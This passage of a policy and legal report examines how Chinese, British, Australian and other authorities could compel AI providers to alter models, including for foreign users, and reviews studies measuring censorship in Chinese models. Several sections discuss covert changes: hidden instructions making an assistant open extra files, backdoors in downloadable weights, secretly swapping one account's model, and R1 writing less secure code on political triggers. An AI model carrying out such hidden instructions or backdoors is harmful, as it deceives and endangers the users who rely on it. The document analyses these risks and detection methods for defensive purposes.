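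The duty to help the security services was Article 28 until amendments renumbered it in January 2026. The amending decision, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, does not change the duty's wording, and Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* confirms that operators' obligations stayed the same. Article 70 punishes refusal with a fine that appears to run from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to a machine translation hosted by the US health agency NIAID. On paper, a company that fails to remove prohibited content can, in the worst cases, lose its licence and be fined 10 million yuan, 20 times the apparent maximum for refusing to help.

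Article 58 also lets officials at provincial level or above summon a company's head if they find a significant security risk in its network. The company must then fix the problem as they require, so officials can in effect order changes, but only for security reasons. Article 24 bans providers from installing malicious programs. A company could cite this ban if an agency asked it for a backdoor, but no public case shows whether that argument works.

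Article 2 limits the law to networks inside mainland China, which CSET's translators note excludes Hong Kong and Macao. A Chinese company that serves foreigners from a data centre in Hong Kong or Frankfurt therefore has a decent argument that Article 30 doesn't apply there, but a company that serves them from Hangzhou has no such argument.

The 2026 amendments widened the law's reach abroad, but they do not let officials give a company instructions about its overseas customers. The old text made foreigners liable for attacking China's critical infrastructure. The new Article 77 covers any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, and allows sanctions such as asset freezes where the consequences are grave (Library of Congress, *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, 2026). China can use it to punish foreign hackers, and perhaps foreign researchers.

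#### The rules on software flaws

Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also bar anyone from sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. They cover hardware and software, so they presumably cover the programs that run a model. It is less clear whether a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards counts as a flaw.

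These rules require disclosure and oblige companies to repair flaws promptly. They don't tell anyone to create a flaw or leave one open. The danger for foreign users is that the state learns of a flaw before they do. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that the ministry was sharing its reports with bodies that included an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

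The government has also shown that it expects companies to report software flaws to it early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used around the world, and told its American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

### How domestic content rules change the weights foreigners download

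The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to that public. The measures therefore do not cover a Chinese company with only foreign customers.

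For the services they do cover, the measures go further than any of the security laws. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites subversion or separatism, harms national unity or damages the country's image. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the problem through steps such as "model optimisation training". This is an explicit, published duty to alter a model's weights, and it gives China a much clearer public legal basis than anything the US government could have cited for retraining Claude.

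#### The tests

Before launching a public chatbot that could influence opinion, a provider has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in TC260-003, published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and keeps the same basic tests. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on it when they review applications, so a company that ignored it would struggle to launch.

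The provider writes its own questions, which cover 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest concern commercial misconduct, other people's rights, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
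| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions in the last test have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything that touches on politics. The model has to give acceptable answers, and the most natural way to get them is through training.

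The rules also cover training data. If more than 5% of a source's material is illegal or harmful, the provider shouldn't use that source. Staff must also check at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand and find at least 98% of them acceptable. During training, the provider should treat safety as one of the main measures of an answer's quality.

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese officials were checking models from ByteDance, Alibaba and several start-ups by asking them batches of questions. An employee of one company said it failed at first without being told exactly why, and needed months of guessing and adjusting to pass.

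#### From a Chinese test to a foreign download

A company can meet these requirements by filtering the training data, rewarding approved answers in later training, or putting a filter around the finished chatbot. A downloaded model retains the effects of the first two methods but does not include the outer filter.

When people ran DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines in early 2025, without the chatbot's outer filter, it still avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or gave the official line on them. Perplexity, an American search company, then retrained R1 to answer questions on these subjects, which suggests that the slant was in the weights and that a skilled user can remove much of it. Testing is needed to establish how strong such effects are and in which languages they appear.

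A company that wants Chinese developers to build on its open-weight model has good reason to release a version that already meets Chinese requirements. People in China can download published weights too, and the 2024 document told Chinese services built on someone else's model to choose one that the authorities had on file. Training a separate uncensored model for export would cost money and bring little benefit at home. Publishing it might also be risky despite the exemption in Article 2, because Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law bans anyone from providing software that contains prohibited information. Nobody has settled whether that includes information encoded in a model's weights.

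China's domestic censorship affects foreign users as a side effect, and it affects everyone who downloads the model in the same way. The rules are likely to slant answers about Taiwan or Xinjiang but unlikely to affect advice about grain tariffs, except China's own.

### Whether a Chinese company could refuse

Lawyers have argued for years about how much the intelligence law requires. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who founded China Law Translate, reads it narrowly, and there is good support for this in the text. Article 7 is among the law's general principles, where Chinese statutes often put broad civic duties that nobody enforces directly. It covers only help that is "in accordance with the law", and the law penalizes obstructing the intelligence agencies, not declining to volunteer.

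Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, made a similar argument to US regulators in 2018. It gave them a legal opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluded that no Chinese law lets the government make manufacturers install backdoors. Yang Jiechi, then China's top diplomat, said much the same at the Munich Security Conference in 2019.

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, objected that the Huawei opinion did not address the question that matters, which is whether a company could refuse the government. He saw no reason to think it could. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and officials have many ways to punish a company without citing the intelligence law. In 2020 they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised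 regulators in public. A state-backed investor holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and can appoint one of its directors.

Western governments mostly read the law broadly. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* treats cooperation as a duty of all citizens and points out that the agencies exist to support Party rule. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to help with intelligence work. That would expose any provider with staff in China who can access the model, even if the provider isn't Chinese. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". This description is fair, but the vagueness also makes it harder to say that the law definitely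 requires a backdoor.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Daum titled his 2024 essay on the subject *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why it Doesn't Matter*. Someone can accept his reading of Article 7 and still agree with Clarke that a company in Hangzhou would do what the Ministry of State Security told it to. For a foreign ministry choosing a model, whether the company would comply is a more useful question than what Article 7 requires, and Clarke is probably right that it would. No Chinese AI company is known to have defied its government as Anthropic defied the Pentagon.

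A company's inability to refuse a government request is not evidence that anyone has made one. China's government wants the world to adopt Chinese models, and one proven backdoor in a popular model would badly damage that effort. An intelligence agency would take that risk only for a target it valued highly. The risk is lower on a hosted service, where the company could change the model's behavior for a single account and undo the change the next day.

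### The evidence for secret changes

No public document, court case or insider account shows that China has secretly ordered a company to alter an AI model for foreign users. There is slightly more evidence that companies have shared user data with the government. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing users' information with Beijing. The official did not publish evidence for this, and the claim did not concern changes to the model.

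CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if they had nothing to do with the programming task. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental side effect of training the model to follow China's content rules than a deliberate backdoor. If that's right, political training can also make a model less competent at unrelated tasks.

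China lacks the sources that would normally reveal a secret order. Chinese AI companies generally publish no figures on demands from their own security services, not even the rough ranges that American companies give, and there is no surveillance court. Journalists and former employees take serious risks if they talk. The lack of known cases is therefore even weaker evidence against secret orders in China than in the United States, but it doesn't prove that such orders exist.

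### China's limits on exporting its own models

In 2026 China also began to try to keep its best models at home. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes the first steps. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved abroad. Investigators were also looking into whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export-control law. In early June the government tightened its control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The newspaper has separately reported that China extended travel curbs to leading AI specialists at private firms.

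The Manus order shows that China can keep a hold on a company that has left the country, since it could still act against Manus's deal with Meta, an American company. A foreign customer who prefers a provider because it has relocated to Singapore should ask where its founders, engineers and technology came from, and whether Beijing could still exert pressure through any of them.

Over the following weeks, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open-weight models and some unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos model and what Washington might do with it. Two months earlier, Chinese legal experts had suggested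 a tiered system in which basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while developers would have to keep the most sensitive models unpublished or restrict them to domestic use.

China made the formal proposal on 16 October. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies and cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) lists chip design and large computing clusters among the other targets.

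Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed a registration process that lets them publish models openly and license them overseas. The account said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs even if the models came under the controls (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It also assured companies that they can continue commercialising "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

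China's proposal would restrict the transfer of the model itself but leave hosted use alone, which is nearly the reverse of the American order of June. Foreign users might prefer this because the service keeps running, but it would also push them towards hosted use, which exposes them most. If the best Chinese models were available only from servers in China, their users' chats would come under the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, and the provider would keep control of the answers. Losing access to future weights would also affect the many American companies that now build on Chinese open-weight models.

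Registration could also give officials leverage. If they decide which models may be exported, they can ask for changes before they approve one, much as the US Commerce Department could with an export licence. China has used technology controls as leverage before. In August 2020, when the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over the sale. Nothing public suggests that DeepSeek or MiniMax had to alter a model to complete their registration.

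China still has no general AI law that might consolidate or limit these powers. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but not in its 2025 plan. Lawmakers instead added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It creates no new power over models used abroad and no new rights for their users.

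## Orders from countries where a model is used, and when their effects cross borders

British and Australian laws let ministers order a company to change its systems and keep the order secret. Both laws cover foreign companies with users in the country, so an American AI provider could receive a secret order from Britain or Australia as well as from the United States. Governments without such a law can still fine the provider or block its service until it makes the change they want. These measures affect users in a third country only if the provider makes the change there too or the order targets those users.

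### Britain's technical capability notices

A British technical capability notice requires a company to build or keep the ability to help carry out warrants. The authorities still need a warrant or similar authorisation to read any messages. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give such a notice to an operator outside the UK and require it to do things there.

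#### Who counts as an operator

The Act applies to "telecommunications operators", a category much broader than phone companies. Under the definitions in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK is an operator, and such services include "facilitating the creation, management or storage" of communications that may travel over a network. Communications can be text, images or any other data, and the sender or recipient can be a machine. A company that runs a hosted chatbot for British users would almost certainly qualify. A company that only publishes a model's weights probably wouldn't, because it plays no part in what people do with their copies.

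*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exempt operators with 10,000 users or fewer from the duties on interception and hacking. They also exclude firms that provide a telecommunications service only as part of banking, insurance or other financial services. Neither of these narrow exemptions would help a large AI provider.

#### What a notice can require

The same regulations list every duty a notice can impose, and all of them concern getting information. A company may have to intercept communications within one working day of receiving a warrant, remove encryption it applied itself where reasonably practicable, and tell the government about new services it is developing. It must also "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" whatever systems it needs for these tasks.

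Under the regulations, therefore, a duty to assist with surveillance in Britain plainly includes engineering work, a question US law leaves open. A notice could probably require an AI provider to drop a promise not to keep chats, or to adapt a safety classifier so that it copies certain conversations. But nothing on the list would cover making a model's answers slanted or less competent.

The duties on hacking, which the Act calls equipment interference, are harder to assess. A notice can require a provider to be able to interfere with equipment to obtain communications or "any other information". A hidden instruction that made the Arvenian ministry's assistant open more files than a task needs might count as interference, if a warrant covered it. Such an instruction would change how the model behaves, and the British wording supports requiring it better than Section 702 does.

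Enforcing such a notice abroad would be difficult, however. Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the government can ask a court to enforce a notice against a company outside the UK only if the notice relates to interception or to communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and how), so it can't do this for a notice that relates only to hacking.

#### National security notices

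Section 252 contains a separate, much broader power. According to *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, a national security notice can require an operator to take "such specified steps" as the minister considers necessary for national security. These can include providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively", and no regulations list the possible steps.

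The government could argue that this wording, read literally, covers slanting the answers a foreign ministry gets. The section also makes anything the notice requires lawful for all purposes, so the ministry would have trouble suing the provider in a British court. A judge might still read the power narrowly, because British courts generally expect clear words from Parliament before they accept that it meant to override basic rights.

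A national security notice can go only to an operator in the United Kingdom, and its main purpose can't be to do something that requires a warrant. The largest American providers have London offices, but the company that legally provides the chatbot may be based elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, develops models in London, while other Google companies sell access to them.

#### Secrecy and review

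A company that receives either kind of notice may not reveal the notice's existence without the minister's permission. Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision after reviewing whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. Notices lapse after two years unless the minister renews them with a commissioner's approval. These checks are stronger than those in China's intelligence law or the Defense Production Act.

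The company can ask the minister to review a notice, and it doesn't have to comply with the disputed parts during the review. But in that time it also can't make changes that would reduce its ability to help the authorities. A provider about to introduce encrypted chats might have to delay them until the review ends, possibly in every country the notice covers. A separate kind of notice can require companies that have already assisted with warrants to tell the government about planned changes in advance.

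### The Apple case

On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had given Apple a technical capability notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys for most data on the user's own devices, so that Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to. The notice reportedly covered users worldwide (timeline in Computer Weekly, *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*).

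Later that month, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it off. It kept the setting everywhere else. Apple could not talk about the notice, but customers could see that the feature was being withdrawn and infer the reason from press reports. Withdrawing the setting only in Britain also limited the harm to users abroad. A hidden way into the encryption would have put all the setting's users at risk, including those in countries that had never asked for access.

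Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That may be true of British accounts, but if the government demanded worldwide access, as reported, the withdrawal can't have satisfied that demand. Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

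#### American objections and the second notice

Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about the British demand and ordered a legal review. President Trump compared it to something you hear about with China. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted a British official as saying that the vice-president was very annoyed and that the Home Office would basically have to back down. On 19 August, Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' encrypted data.

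Britain reportedly issued a new order that September, and the *Financial Times* quoted British government figures saying Washington was no longer pressing them to rescind it. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, describes the new order as covering only UK users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

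American pressure seems to have protected iCloud users in every country outside Britain, though Gabbard spoke only of Americans. An Arvenian user benefited because Apple is an American company and the White House took an interest. They could not have expected that help if the United States had made the demand itself or agreed to it with Britain.

#### The tribunal's ruling

The government kept refusing to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In February 2026 the information regulator allowed it to give the same answer to a freedom of information request, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal in a letter that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president but forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

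On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) partly ended this secrecy by confirming that Apple had received a notice. The government had told the tribunal that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, and that an inquiry into the press leaks had found no government source. The judges instead inferred that the government had authorised the briefings, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). They also concluded that official confirmation would tell hostile states very little they didn't already know.

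Keenan and Basri (2026) write in *The Ticker Tape* that no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The contents of the notice are still secret. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still can't turn the setting on.

Apple mainly argues that the Act doesn't let the government regulate which security or privacy features a company offers. It also argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. If the government's view prevails, it could probably use the same power to stop an AI provider from offering British users a chatbot whose conversations the provider can't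 read.

No public source shows that Britain has given an AI provider either kind of notice. This is weak evidence that it hasn't, since official confirmation of the Apple notice took almost two years, even though there were leaks in two countries and Apple was very rich and willing to fight.

### Australia's ban on "systemic weakness"

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 created three tools for getting help from companies. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it can already give, and a technical capability notice compels it to build a new ability. The attorney-general issues capability notices with the communications minister's approval and doesn't need a judge's agreement. A company can first have a technical expert and a retired judge assess the proposed notice. The Act covers any electronic service with at least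 one user in Australia, so it would cover every major chatbot.

The kinds of help the Act lists are close to what a covert change to a model would involve. They include modifying the characteristics of a service, substituting one service for another, and concealing that anything has been done covertly. A provider that secretly sent one account's messages to a different model would arguably be doing all three. However, the item on concealment excludes false statements and dishonest conduct, so it would not cover telling a customer that nothing had changed.

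Australian compulsory notices must serve national security or the enforcement of laws against serious crime. A notice requiring a company to make the Arvenian ministry's tariff papers worse would be hard to justify on either ground. Voluntary requests can serve wider purposes, and Australia's foreign intelligence service can make them in the interests of the country's "national economic well-being". A company that agrees gets immunity from civil claims under Australian law. If Australia also sells grain, it might have an economic reason to ask, and a company that wanted good relations with Canberra could help without an order.

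Under the Act's best-known safeguard, a notice can't make a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, such as encryption or a login system, or stop the company from fixing one. A weakness is systemic if it affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person.

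This gives ordinary users some protection, though critics have complained since 2018 that it's unclear how broad a "class of technology" is. It would protect the Arvenian ministry much less. A change to one official's account is selective, and a slanted answer doesn't weaken any electronic protection, so the ban probably wouldn't apply. A backdoor in downloadable weights would affect everyone who used them, but the government could still argue that a model's tendency to give honest advice isn't electronic protection.

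A person who reveals a notice risks up to five years in prison. Companies have a defence for not complying if the notice required them to do something in another country that would break that country's law. The annual reports on the Act's first years show that police forces made voluntary requests and that the attorney-general issued no technical capability notices for police. Figures for ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, aren't public. No use of the Act to change an AI model is publicly known.

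### Regulators that demand changes to content

#### The Grok orders

Most governments that want a chatbot to behave differently act in public. They did so in January 2026, after X users used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission soon opened another. India demanded a review of the system, and California's attorney general told xAI to stop producing and distributing the images.

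The company responded with several changes, and only some of them depended on where the user was.

| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Loss of access to Grok | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines |
| No new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear | Places where such pictures are illegal |
| No editing of photos to put real people in revealing clothes, through Grok's account on X | Everywhere |
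| Image tools on Grok's X account for paying users only | Everywhere |

The three Asian governments lifted their blocks within weeks, after receiving assurances about new safeguards. The blocks gave them leverage, which plainly affected what Grok would do for their residents. It is harder to say whether the blocks also caused the worldwide changes, because X faced demands from many governments at once, including the state where xAI has its main offices, and had commercial reasons to end a scandal over images of children.

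The worldwide changes also applied only to Grok's account on X, and reporters soon found that the separate Grok app and website could still produce similar images. A foreign regulator checking whether a provider has done what it promised should test every way users can reach the model, from more than one country.

#### Canada and OpenAI

Canada pressed OpenAI over when it reports users to the police, which concerns monitoring rather than the model's answers. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent conversations. Its staff had considered alerting the police but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent plan to hurt people.

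Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and the government made clear it might legislate. Within days the company promised to make its referral criteria more flexible, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and get better at catching banned users who open new accounts. It said it would have reported the June account under the new criteria.

Canada secured the new criteria without issuing an order. The police contact is local, but the criteria appear to apply to users everywhere, perhaps because a company would struggle to defend a higher threshold for reporting threats against a school in Kenya than against one in Canada. A novelist in Nairobi who drafts a violent scene with ChatGPT may therefore be slightly more likely to be reported to the police because of a Canadian minister's intervention.

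### Courts that order changes worldwide

Courts have disagreed for years over whether one country can make an internet company remove content worldwide. Their main rulings concern search results and social media posts, and none involves an AI model.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. The company had been selling products that copied Equustek's technology, in defiance of court orders. Google had removed hundreds of pages from its Canadian site, but buyers could still find them through its other sites. The judges held, by seven votes to two, that only a worldwide order would work. They said Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it would break another country's law.

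Google then persuaded a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. It took this ruling back to Canada, but a British Columbia judge refused to lift the order because American law did not forbid Google to remove the sites, and the ruling only meant that nobody in America could force it to. A provider that relies on a conflict of laws may therefore have to show that obeying one country would break the law of the other, which is usually not the case.

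The European Union's highest court reached a similar result in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), about insults aimed at an Austrian politician. It held that EU law on internet hosts doesn't stop a national court from ordering a host to remove a post, and posts with equivalent content, worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. The equivalent posts must be similar enough that the host can find them without making its own legal judgment.

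Nine days earlier, in *Google v. CNIL*, the same court had been more cautious. The French privacy regulator had fined Google €100,000 for removing links under the "right to be forgotten" only from its European sites. The court held that EU law doesn't require worldwide removal, but that Google must at least seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching the links through other versions of its site. It added that EU law doesn't forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. The two rulings are consistent, since both allow worldwide orders under national law without requiring them.

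An AI provider would find such orders harder to carry out than Google or Facebook did. A search engine can delete an address from its index, but a model writes a new answer each time, so its provider has to block a claim however it is worded. A court could sensibly order a provider to block one false claim about a named person. An order to stop the model defaming that person at all would require the kind of judgment that hosts don't have to make under the *Glawischnig-Piesczek* ruling. An AI company may not have that protection, because the EU rules in question were written for businesses that store other people's posts, and a chatbot's answers are arguably the company's own.

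### When a provider changes a model everywhere

Whether a change ordered by one country reaches users elsewhere depends largely on the cost of keeping separate versions. Changes to the weights tend to reach users in other countries because training and maintaining a second model for one country is expensive. This is why Chinese content rules affect people who download Chinese models abroad. A provider can easily limit a filter or hidden instruction to one country because varying it costs little.

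A change that costs the provider little can also spread to other countries if few people mind it. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery, which he had in fact helped to expose. By late 2024, users in other countries had noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write his name. No court had ordered this. A worldwide filter on one name was presumably simpler than a local one and lost OpenAI almost no business, although it was a nuisance for other people named Brian Hood.

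A provider can keep a change local only if it can tell which users the change is for. An internet address identifies a user's country fairly reliably, unless the user hides it with a virtual private network. Nationality is much harder to check. Because Anthropic could not check it in June 2026, an American ban on foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. Business customers are the easiest to separate because the provider has a contract and billing address for each one. The provider can therefore more easily exempt a foreign ministry from another country's rules, or single it out.

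Conflicts between countries' laws usually push providers to limit changes to the country that demands them. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies, including Apple, Google's parent company and Microsoft, that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' encryption or censored Americans to satisfy foreign governments. He noted that companies might be tempted to simplify compliance by applying one policy to everyone. The warning gives American providers a reason to confine British or European demands to Britain or Europe. It does not protect users in Arvenia, because a provider can apply either set of rules to them without going against the warning.

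Market size affects whether a provider responds and how much it will spend. Apple gave up a feature in Britain but kept selling phones there. The EU can realistically expect a company to redesign a product for its market, and once the company has paid for the new design, it may use it elsewhere. A small country like Arvenia might get a provider to add a warning or block a topic for Arvenian addresses, but the provider would probably leave if Arvenia demanded a retrained model.

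## Measuring whose values a model serves

A slanted answer alone doesn't show whether the slant came from a government order, the text the model learned from, the company's own caution or the wording of the question. Researchers try to separate these causes by comparing answers, and have mostly studied Chinese models. Their results show fairly clearly that many of these models avoid or distort subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, including for users abroad. No published test shows that a government had a model changed specifically for foreign users.

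### What each comparison can rule out

The basic method is to change one thing at a time and keep the questions the same.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights on the provider's service and on independent hardware | Something outside the weights, such as a filter or hidden instruction, affects the answers | Who wanted it there |
| Same questions in several languages | The slant comes partly from text or training in one language | Whether a state shaped that text |
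| Same model before and after its later training | The company's later training introduced the slant | Whether the company intended it |
| Models from several countries | The slant isn't common to all models | Which difference between the countries caused it |

If a model run from downloaded weights refuses the same questions as the hosted chatbot, a filter on the provider's computers can't be the only cause of the refusals.

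Outsiders can't make all of these comparisons for every model. The first requires published weights, and the third requires the company to publish the model as it was before later training. Neither is possible with Claude or ChatGPT. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that, with closed models like these, nobody outside the company can distinguish the effects of the weights from those of an external filter.

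Testers also need control questions, because models refuse many requests for reasons unrelated to any state. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused around 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, which almost any model would have refused, so it would have been a mistake to count those refusals as Chinese censorship.

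A good control is to change only the country in a request. The Arvenian ministry could ask its assistant to argue for a higher tariff on Belmark's grain, then swap the two countries' names and compare the drafts. It would have to repeat this many times, because models answer the same question differently each time. It should also test the model on its real work, because a model that is evasive about Tiananmen Square may still give good advice about grain, and the reverse is also possible.

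### Tests of Chinese models

#### Filters and weights

Chinese chatbots censor answers in at least two places. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive questions to five hosted services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. They asked each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the server. They found filters that blocked questions, search results and finished answers. Sometimes the server sent a nearly complete answer that the browser didn't show. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, saw this happen on screen when DeepSeek typed out a response about protests in the city of Jiangyou and then removed it.

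In those cases the model would have answered, but a separate filter stopped it. To study the censorship that remains in the weights, Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and three non-Chinese models answered. They kept only prompts that R1 censored, so this number doesn't measure how often R1 censors in general.

R1 openly refused in only 2.7% of the censored answers. In the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock positive statement about China, so a tester who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censored answers.

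#### Before and after later training

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after its later training. The method adjusts the earlier model until its internal activity matches the finished model's on harmless text, and is then used to find topics where the two still differ. China-sensitive politics showed the largest remaining difference of any topic group. In Meta's Llama 2, used as a control, the difference for that group was below the average for harmless topics.

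This makes it unlikely that Qwen's sensitivity comes simply from Chinese text in early training. It doesn't prove intent, because the comparison can't separate deliberate changes from the many side effects of later training.

#### Models from several countries

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on Chinese social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

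| Model | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese weapons scientist. But the lowest inaccuracy rate among the Chinese models was about 8%, within the American range.

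Pan and Xu also tested innocent explanations for why Chinese models censored more than American ones. The models censored more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. It should have been large if Chinese training text were responsible. The gap also mostly disappeared on 30 less sensitive questions, where it should have remained if weaker technology or different customers were responsible.

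The release dates also fit the explanation that regulation caused the censorship. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before China's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023. However, it also came out of a university, which might explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation was the cause.

Official statements strengthen the case. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese internet regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which says that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. This is direct evidence that the state got companies to change their AI systems for the domestic market, and there is good evidence that foreigners encounter some of the results.

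To isolate the political pattern more precisely, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help criticise the government, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution wouldn't produce this pattern, which earlier research also found in Chinese social media censorship.

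Comparisons between countries can mislead when the sample is small. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that a first screen with a sample of eight suggested that many non-Chinese models also treated China-sensitive subjects differently. The effect later proved to be concentrated in Chinese models, although Amazon's Nova also showed a difference of 38 percentage points. Amazon is presumably not acting on orders from Beijing, and the paper suggests that Nova's training data may be responsible.

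#### The US government's evaluations

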